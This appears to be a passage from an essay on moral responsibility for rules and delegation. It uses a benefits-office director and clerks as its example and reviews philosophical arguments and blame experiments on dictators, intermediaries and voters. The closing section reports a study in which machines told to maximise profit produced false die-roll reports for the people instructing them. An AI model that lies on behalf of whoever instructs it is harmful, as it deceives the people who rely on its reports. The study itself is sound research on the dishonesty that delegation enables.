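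The clerk's position differs importantly from the soldier's because refusing a late application is lawful. Clerks also have good reasons not to depart from a rule whenever they think it would be best. Rawls used an extreme example to show that an act that seems useful in one case can be very hard to justify as a power that officials hold. Critics said that utilitarians, who judge what is right by its effects on everyone's welfare, would have to frame an innocent person if this deterred enough crime. Rawls asked what it would be like to give officials the authority to do this, and called the resulting institution "telishment". Nobody could easily check what the officials were doing, and citizens would never know whether a convict was guilty or whether they themselves might be framed next.

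Granting a late application is far less dangerous than framing someone, but applicants would still lose something if the result depended on which clerk opened the file. It seems reasonable to expect free clerks to follow a lawful rule in most cases and to depart from it when the wrong is both obvious and serious. The "manifestly unlawful" standard sets roughly the same threshold for soldiers. Rawls allowed a similar exception for promises. Someone can't defend breaking a promise by saying that doing so was best on the whole, but may be able to say that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences.

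People who give bad orders may also wrong those who obey them. In *Distributing Responsibility*, Tadros (2020) imagines a teacher deciding where to seat two similar seven-year-olds, Billy and Bobby. Whoever sits next to Jack will become his friend and, at 20, will commit a serious assault at Jack's urging. If the teacher seats Billy next to Jack, Billy is still responsible for the assault, which is bad for him even apart from the risk of prison. Tadros says that if he were Billy's parent, he would rather Billy were innocent and wrongly convicted than guilty and unpunished.

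If Tadros is right, a commander who orders a crime harms the soldiers as well as the victims. Similarly, a director who adds a "grant" button only to shift the blame harms the clerks by making them responsible for refusals they could not otherwise have prevented.

### Writers bound by their own rules

Suppose the director writes the deadline rule, has software enforce it, and then moves to another job in the same office. A year later, while covering for a sick clerk, the former director opens a late application from someone who was in hospital. The screen offers only "refuse", and they no longer have the power to change the rule. They have no more control than any other clerk bound by the rule, but "I had no choice" sounds much less convincing coming from them.

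The tracing principle explains why. Under this principle, people can be responsible for something they couldn't avoid or didn't understand if it resulted from an earlier action for which they were responsible. The usual example is a drunk driver who can no longer control the car but was free not to start drinking. The formal test of counterfactual responsibility gives a similar result, because on the day they wrote the rule, the former director could have prevented the refusal.

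Blomberg argues that people can be just as responsible for what follows from an earlier choice as for what they are doing now. We blame a drunk driver less than a murderer because the driver was reckless, not because the choice to drink came earlier. A driver who got drunk in order to run people over would be fully to blame. By the same reasoning, how much we should blame the former director for this refusal depends on what they intended and foresaw when they wrote the rule.

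Some philosophers reject tracing because they think people are responsible only for what they directly control. They could blame the director for writing a careless rule, but they would blame the director equally whether or not anyone in the hospital then happened to apply it. Blomberg assumes without argument that results matter.

Other critics doubt that the earlier self could have foreseen enough. The philosopher Manuel Vargas described Jeff, who deliberately turned himself into a jerk as a teenager to be popular. Years later, as a manager, he lays people off in a needlessly cruel way. Jeff seems to blame for the cruelty, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen it. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that he only had to foresee that he would treat people badly. This reply works even better for rule-writers, whose job is to think about types of case. The director only needed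 to foresee that a strict deadline would shut out people with good reasons for being late, not that it would shut out this particular applicant.

Tracing is unnecessary if the rule binds its writer only morally. Rawls thought that the point of promising is to give up the right to judge the case on its merits later, so that other people can plan. But people who have made a promise are still able to break it. A director who announces "no exceptions" and then refuses someone in hospital is choosing to refuse them, and is responsible for that choice as well as for the announcement.

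### Reasoning as a legislator

According to some moral theories, everyone should think like a rule-writer. Before acting, we should ask which general rule would be best for situations like this one, and then follow it. If these theories are right, clerks can't leave the question of which rule is best to the director.

Tuckness illustrates the appeal of this approach with a choice the legislator faces outside the chamber. A campaign donor asks for help winning a government contract. The donor would do a reasonable job, the favour would probably stay secret, and the donor's money would help the legislator keep supporting good causes. On its own, the favour may seem to do more good than harm. But if legislators generally did such favours, the government would get worse value and the public would stop trusting it. Thinking about a general rule explains why the legislator should refuse. It also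 fits the golden rule, and it explains why it is wrong to walk across a perfect lawn even though one person's footsteps do no visible damage.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised the best-known objection, which is that if we want a rule only for its good consequences, it seems superstitious to follow it when we know that breaking it would have better ones. Tuckness thinks history helps explain the problem. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, many of the writers who reasoned as legislators believed that a benevolent God had actually enacted the best rules, so they were trying to work out what the law was rather than imagining one. Tuckness argues that people without this belief can still reason as legislators if they combine concern for consequences with other moral commitments.

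Murphy's objection also applies to theories that are not based only on consequences. Real legislators can consider what will happen when people follow a law, because courts and police make sure that most people do. Somebody who is only imagining a moral law has no reason to expect people to follow it. Suppose you devise a better, stricter zoning code for New York City. It would be mad to tell your neighbours that their legal building work is morally forbidden because it would break your code.

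The same problem affects more serious examples. If everyone accepted a rule that allowed people to take a kidney by force to save a life, we would all live in fear. But hardly anyone accepts this rule, so Murphy asks how that imagined fear could help explain why it would be wrong to take someone's kidney today.

Defenders of these theories have tried to make the assumption more realistic. Brad Hooker judges moral codes by what would happen if 90% of people accepted them. Murphy objects that a code designed for 90% acceptance could require pointless or harmful actions if only 60% accepted it. Derek Parfit suggested rules that take account of how many people are following them. But the effects of a rule that 60% of people accept also depend on how the other 40% behave, and they might be psychopaths or conscientious followers of some other morality. Jussi Suikkanen proposed assuming that they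 would resemble the people who reject conventional morality now. Murphy replies that someone who rejected a new code might stick with conventional morality.

None of this is a problem for the director, who is making a rule and can estimate how many clerks will follow it. A free clerk considering whether to waive the deadline can't make a rule for other clerks, so "What if every clerk did that?" is a weaker objection than it sounds. Murphy thinks such questions have force mainly when most people are not doing the thing. Someone who litters on a clean street takes unfair advantage of the people who keep it clean, but if everyone litters, there is nobody to take advantage of. Similarly, a clerk who waives the deadline for a friend while colleagues enforce it is being unfair, but a clerk who waives it for someone who was in hospital is much less clearly taking advantage of anybody.

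Murphy would have the clerk compare the reasons for refusing this applicant with the applicant's reasons to object. The clerk must also be prepared to treat relevantly similar cases the same way in future. For a clerk who will handle thousands of applications, this comes close to choosing a rule. Since the clerk will follow that rule, the clerk can reasonably consider what will happen as a result.

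## How people blame those who delegate, instruct and carry out

Economists and psychologists have run many experiments on how much people blame those in positions like the director's and the clerk's. The results can't settle the moral question of how much blame the two deserve, because many people can blame the wrong person. But they show which facts about control people respond to, and whether someone in the director's position can escape blame by leaving the decision to another person.

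### Handing over an unfair decision

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, called the dictator, could choose a fair split that gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair split that gave 9 points each to the dictator and a second player, the delegate, and 1 point each to two receivers. The dictator could also leave the decision to the delegate, who then had to choose one of the two splits.

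After the decision, the computer picked one receiver, who could spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. All receivers stated in advance what they would do in each possible situation. The main version had 144 participants, including 72 receivers. In another version, with 132 participants, the dictator could delegate only to a die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. The table shows the average number of points that receivers took after an unfair split.

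| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

When the delegate chose the unfair split, both players were counterfactually responsible for it, because the dictator could have guaranteed a fair split at the start and the delegate could have guaranteed one later. But receivers took three times as many points from the delegate as from the dictator. They gave the dictator's earlier opportunity a little weight, since the dictator lost 1.31 points, while a delegate who never got to decide lost 0.75.

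Dictators could therefore expect to earn the most by delegating, which yielded 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Many seem to have realized this, because 56% delegated when receivers could punish them and only 17% did when receivers couldn't. Bartling and Fischbacher also ran a ten-round version to test whether receivers would eventually see through the tactic. Receivers kept punishing mainly the delegate, and the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

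The receivers were not obviously wrong. In the main version, 12 of the 20 delegates who had to decide chose the fair split, as did 10 of the 16 dictators who decided for themselves. Delegating barely raised the chance of an unfair split, so it did the receivers little harm on average. A dictator who delegated only to avoid punishment might still deserve blame for that motive, but receivers could not observe it.

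### Responsibility as a share of the increase in probability

Bartling and Fischbacher turned this thought into a measure. Before anyone moves, an observer has some idea of how likely the bad outcome is, based on how people usually behave. Each move can then raise or lower that probability. If the bad outcome occurs, a player's responsibility is:

responsibility = increase due to this player's moves / total increase due to all players' moves

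A player whose moves lowered the probability of the bad outcome overall scores 0, and increases due to chance don't count towards the total. If the bad outcome doesn't occur, everyone scores 0.

For example, in one version the dictator could choose the fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split directly. A separate group of participants expected 62% of dictators to delegate and 39% of delegates to be unfair, so the probability of an unfair split started at about 24% (0.62 × 0.39). Delegating raised it to 39%, and the delegate's unfair choice raised it to 100%. The dictator's share of this increase was therefore 15/76 ≈ 0.20 and the delegate's was 61/76 ≈ 0.80. In the main version, where most people expected dictators and delegates to behave much alike, the average shares were 0.02 and 0.98.

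To test the measure, Bartling and Fischbacher calculated how much of the variation in punishment it explained, and compared it with simpler explanations.

| Explanation of the punishment | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Whether the split was unfair | 21% |
| How unkind the player's move was | 29% |
| Unfairness and unkindness multiplied together | 37% |
| Responsibility | 42% |
| All of these | 43% |

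The responsibility measure explained punishment best, and the other explanations added almost nothing to it. More than half of the variation in punishment remained unexplained, partly because receivers differed widely. When the dictator chose the unfair split, 29 of the 71 receivers with usable answers took all seven points from the dictator, and 19 punished nobody.

The measure gives an appealing answer when the clerk is free to break the director's rule but usually follows it. Suppose an applicant thinks the director is equally likely to write a rule that refuses the application or one that grants it, and that the clerk follows any rule 95% of the time. The probability of a refusal starts at 50%. The director's rule raises it by 45 percentage points to 95%, and the clerk's click raises it by another 5 to 100%, so the measure assigns 90% of the responsibility to the director and 10% to the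 clerk.

However, Engl (2022), in *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution*, points out that people who do exactly what everyone expects get no responsibility, even if their action was decisive. If the whole town knows that a clerk who is free to choose refuses every late application, another refusal adds nothing to the probability and the clerk scores 0. The ResQu score had the same fault. This may not matter for predicting how students punish each other in a laboratory, but if the score were used to judge what people deserve, it would excuse anyone with a well-known habit of doing wrong.

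### An intermediary who can't be fair

Delegates in the Zurich experiment could have chosen the fair split, so it made sense to blame them for not doing so. The economists Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman took that option away from the delegate. Their dictators divided $20 among four people and could give everyone $5. Two unfair splits each gave the dictator and an intermediary $9, one recipient $2 and the other nothing, and differed only in which recipient got the $2. The dictator could choose any of the three splits or delegate, but the intermediary could choose only between the unfair ones. In a second version, the intermediary could only click a button that made the computer pick one of the unfair splits at random.

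As before, a recipient could pay to punish the others, this time giving up $1 to take away as much as $7. Oexl's thesis gives these average deductions, based on 81 recipients in the first version and 32 in the second:

| Intermediary's power | How the unfair split came about | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses between unfair splits | Dictator chose it | $2.58 | $0.95 |
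| Chooses between unfair splits | Dictator delegated | $1.92 | $1.72 |
| Starts a random draw | Dictator chose it | $2.17 | $1.06 |
| Starts a random draw | Dictator delegated | $1.64 | $1.20 |

Recipients took about a quarter less from a dictator who delegated than from one who chose an unfair split directly, although both made an unfair split certain. Neither type of intermediary could have made the result fair, but recipients took almost twice as much from one who chose between the unfair splits as from one who did nothing.

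This is good evidence that people don't base blame only on what someone could have prevented. The intermediary could not have prevented an unfair split, so has no responsibility for it under the counterfactual test. The intermediary also scores 0 on Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, because an unfair split was already certain by the intermediary's turn.

In the random version, delegation increased the losses of the intermediary who clicked the button by only 14 cents, which could easily be due to chance. It increased the losses of the intermediary who made a choice by 77 cents. Recipients therefore don't seem to have punished everyone who took part in producing an unfair split. Making a choice seems to attract blame, even when every available choice is unfair. The second version was small, but the 63-cent gap between the two increases is more than twice its standard error, if we combine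 the errors that Oexl gives for each.

The intermediary controlled who got nothing, and recipients may have been angry with the intermediary for that choice. But recipients who got the $2 punished the intermediary about as much as those who got nothing, so a personal grievance doesn't explain the pattern very well.

The clerk whose only buttons are "refuse by letter" and "refuse by email" is in a similar position. If applicants react like these recipients, they may blame this clerk more than a clerk with a single "refuse" button. That would be unfair, since the extra button doesn't help an applicant who needs the money. A director could add it to shift some of the blame to the clerk, which would cost less than adding a "grant" button.

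Taking money from someone is only an indirect sign of blame. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objected that players in these games may not think an unequal split is wrong. Hill gave people descriptions of a legislature delegating policy to an administrative agency and asked them directly how blameworthy each was. Participants blamed the legislature significantly less when it acted through an agency than when it produced the same result itself, even if the agency had effectively no power to change the outcome. So the dictator's discount also appears when people only express an opinion, in a setting much closer to the benefits office.

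### Deciding, carrying out and announcing

Despite what these results might suggest, blame does not always move to whoever is nearest to the harm. Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues (2020), in *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, found an exception when one party made the decision and another carried it out. They gave 144 people a description of an oil spill based on the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, with invented company names. One company had made all the decisions about installing the rig, another had installed it, and a third owned it.

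| Company's role | Blame, out of 100 | Intent, out of 100 | Fine, as a share of monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the decisions | 78.8 | 51.2 | 74.9% |
| Installed the rig | 60.8 | 38.1 | 61.2% |
| Owned the rig | 46.5 | 35.0 | 49.2% |

These results fit the games fairly well if people mainly blame whoever made the decision. A dictator who delegates gives the decision away, while the first oil company kept it and left only the work to someone else. Applicants would then mostly blame the director if they thought the clerk was just carrying out a rule, and the clerk if they thought the director had left the case to the clerk's judgement.

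The oil company that made the decisions had also failed to activate a device that would have prevented the spill. Some of the extra blame was probably for that failure, so the 18-point gap is hard to interpret. The company that installed the rig also got a good deal of blame, more than we would expect if people treated it as a mere tool.

People are known to blame a decision-maker when an action has a bad result but give little praise when the same action has a good one. In a second experiment and a replication, Gantman and colleagues found this asymmetry in judgments of people who made a decision but not of those who carried it out. They take this as a sign that we judge those who carry out decisions less in moral terms.

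They also describe a study by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw, in which a government caused a food shortage and hungry workers then attacked a village. When the government had caused the shortage in order to bring about the attack, participants held it more responsible than the workers. When it had not intended the attack, they blamed the workers more. Blomberg would agree that the government's intention makes the government more to blame, but he would ask why it should make the workers less to blame, since they did the same thing in both versions. People seem to treat blame partly as a fixed amount to be divided, a view Blomberg rejects.

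Someone who only announces a decision can also be blamed. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told recipients how money had been split. Where blame could be shifted, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily when the spokesperson announced an unfair split. The researchers attribute this to how spokespersons delivered the news. So a director who delegates a decision may escape some blame, but one who makes the decision and sends a clerk to explain it could be blamed more than if they had explained it themselves.

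### How close someone came to being decisive

Blame also depends on how much difference a person's action made. In a study of a team game that Gantman and colleagues mention, Ro'i Zultan, Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado found that people gave more blame for a loss to players whose performance was more pivotal, meaning it came closer to deciding the result. This may be another reason people place less blame on those who carry out orders, since someone else could often have taken their place.

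Engl built a general theory around this idea, starting from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. The first part of the theory, responsibility after the event, applies that degree to players' strategies, so it is 0 for anyone whose strategy could never have been decisive. The second part, responsibility before the event, is the value of the first part that an observer would have expected when the person first had to act. The overall score is:

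responsibility = γ × (responsibility before the event) + (1 − γ) × (responsibility after the event)

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and varies from one observer to another. The second part matters when luck is involved. If two people fire guns and each kills a bystander, both were decisive, even if one had a 90% chance of killing someone and the other only a 10% chance. Under Engl's theory, the shooter with the 90% chance is more responsible, unless the observer ignores these prior chances.

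Engl tested the theory on 99 participants in Cologne, using four abstract scenarios about two people, A and B. Each scenario had two variants, and participants rated how responsible A was for the result in both. The table shows how many chose the highest rating, "very". All 99 participants saw the first scenario, 60 saw the second, and 39 saw the third and fourth.

| Variant where the theory predicts more responsibility | "Very" | Variant where it predicts less | "Very" |
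|---|---|---|---|
| The result needed both A's and B's actions | 58% | Either action was enough | 35% |
| B was 90% likely to act in the way that made A's choice produce the result | 88% | B was 10% likely to do so | 27% |
| A let B decide, and B chose a result that A could have ruled out | 26% | A let B decide, and B chose the result that A could have imposed anyway | 5% |
| A imposed a result that B would probably have avoided | 87% | A imposed a result that B would probably have chosen too | 41% |

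All four differences were in the predicted direction and statistically significant. The last scenario is especially relevant to rule-writers because B acted in neither variant. Participants judged A by what B would probably have done. Similarly, we have to ask what the clerk would have done under a kinder rule before deciding how much difference the director made.

The theory predicted the ratings themselves less accurately. In the less responsible variant of the third scenario, A could not have prevented the result, since the only alternative was to impose it directly. The theory therefore gives A a score of 0, but 74% of participants gave A at least a little responsibility. The same problem arises with Oexl and Grossman's intermediary, who could never have changed whether the split was unfair.

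The comparisons also call for caution because participants saw both variants on one screen, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. And they earned €6 if their answer in a randomly chosen scenario matched the most common one in their session, so they had a reason to report what they thought others would say instead of what they believed. That makes the study better evidence about shared expectations than about private moral judgements.

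In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff and colleagues (2021) asked participants to judge members of political committees who had voted on a policy. Judgements of responsibility depended on how important a member's vote was to the result and how surprising it was, since a surprising vote reveals more about the voter. Importance mattered more when participants judged responsibility, and surprise mattered more when they judged how wrong the vote was.

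### The first vote and the deciding vote

When people vote in turn, the first voter and the deciding voter are often different people. Bartling and colleagues studied this in 2015 with groups of three voters and three recipients. The voters chose one at a time between 5 points for everyone and an unfair split of 9 points for each voter and 1 for each recipient. Recipients punished the deciding voter most.

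In *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, Kraus (2026) repeated the experiment, with several changes, on 270 participants in Hamburg and got a different answer. Across all unfair results, the first person to vote for the unfair split lost an average of 2.30 points, and the person who cast the deciding vote lost 1.82. The next table compares the two experiments for each order of votes in which exactly two people voted for the unfair split.

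| Order of votes | 2015: first unfair voter | 2015: deciding voter | Kraus: first unfair voter | Kraus: deciding voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair, unfair, fair | 1.86 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Unfair, fair, unfair | 1.68 | 2.39 | 2.67 | 2.01 |
| Fair, unfair, unfair | 1.83 | 2.33 | 2.64 | 1.58 |

The averages make the reversal look clearer than it is. In Kraus's data, the gap between the first unfair voter and the deciding voter is statistically significant only in the bottom row. Casting the deciding vote still added almost a point of punishment after Kraus accounted for the other motives.

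It is hard to know what caused the change. Kraus preselected one of the splits as a default, assigned some participants to roles by their school grades, and had recipients respond to what happened instead of stating in advance how they would respond to every possibility. The method of assigning roles made no significant difference, but the other two design changes or the different group of students might have.

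In *Blame and Praise* (Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022), each group had five voters and five recipients, and each of the three versions of the experiment had about 30 recipients. When recipients could only punish, they took an average of 1.52 points from the voter who cast the deciding vote for an unfair split, 1.18 from the first voter to support it and 0.99 from the second. The last two figures did not differ significantly. When recipients could either punish or reward, they did not treat the deciding voter differently.

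These averages also hide large differences between recipients. Half of the recipients who could only punish took few or no points from anyone. Most of the others mainly punished either the deciding voter or everyone who had voted for the unfair split, and two mainly punished the first person to vote for it. Anselm and colleagues also tracked recipients' eyes and found that they did not look especially at the deciding voter, even though they punished that voter most.

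In both Kraus's experiment and Anselm and colleagues' experiment, how a person had voted was the best single predictor of punishment. It explained more than whether the person had cast the first unfair vote or the deciding one. In Anselm and colleagues' data, it also explained more than Engl's measure and Bartling and Fischbacher's.

People punished the third of three voters for choosing the unfair split even when the first two had already secured it. Such a voter lost 0.86 points in the 2015 experiment and 0.87 in Kraus's, while one who voted for the fair split lost only 0.26 and 0.09, respectively. Engl's theory assigns the third voter in this case no responsibility, because their vote could not have been decisive.

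This looks like the intuition behind Frankfurt's examples. A pointless vote for the unfair split still shows what the voter was willing to do, much as a bound clerk shows it by reading the file and gladly confirming the refusal. In this case, people's reactions may be a better guide to blame than the measures of control, provided we blame the voter for the attitude and not for the recipients' losses.

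### Writing instructions for a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues studied how people behave when they give the instructions. Participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they had a reason to lie. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them, and instructed it by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a broad goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

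About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine and only 12–16% when they set it a goal. An explicit rule was a rule in the strict sense, because it specified what to report for each of the six faces of the die. Only one of the 6⁶ = 46,656 possible rules is completely honest. To cheat, a rule-writer had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six after rolling a two, whereas someone who set a goal could ask for profit and leave the machine to work out how to lie.

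Delegation therefore seems to make it easier to do wrong, especially when the instructions are vague. Köbis and colleagues' honesty figures measure what people did when they gave instructions, not how much anyone blamed them. Vague instructions don't make cheating more excusable, because a person who turns the dial towards profit expecting the machine to lie intends the same false reports as a person who writes them into a rule.

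A director can be vague with clerks in the same way. Few directors would be willing to write "refuse people who were in hospital on the day of the deadline". Telling the clerks to cut spending by a tenth, and not asking whose applications they refused, is much easier.
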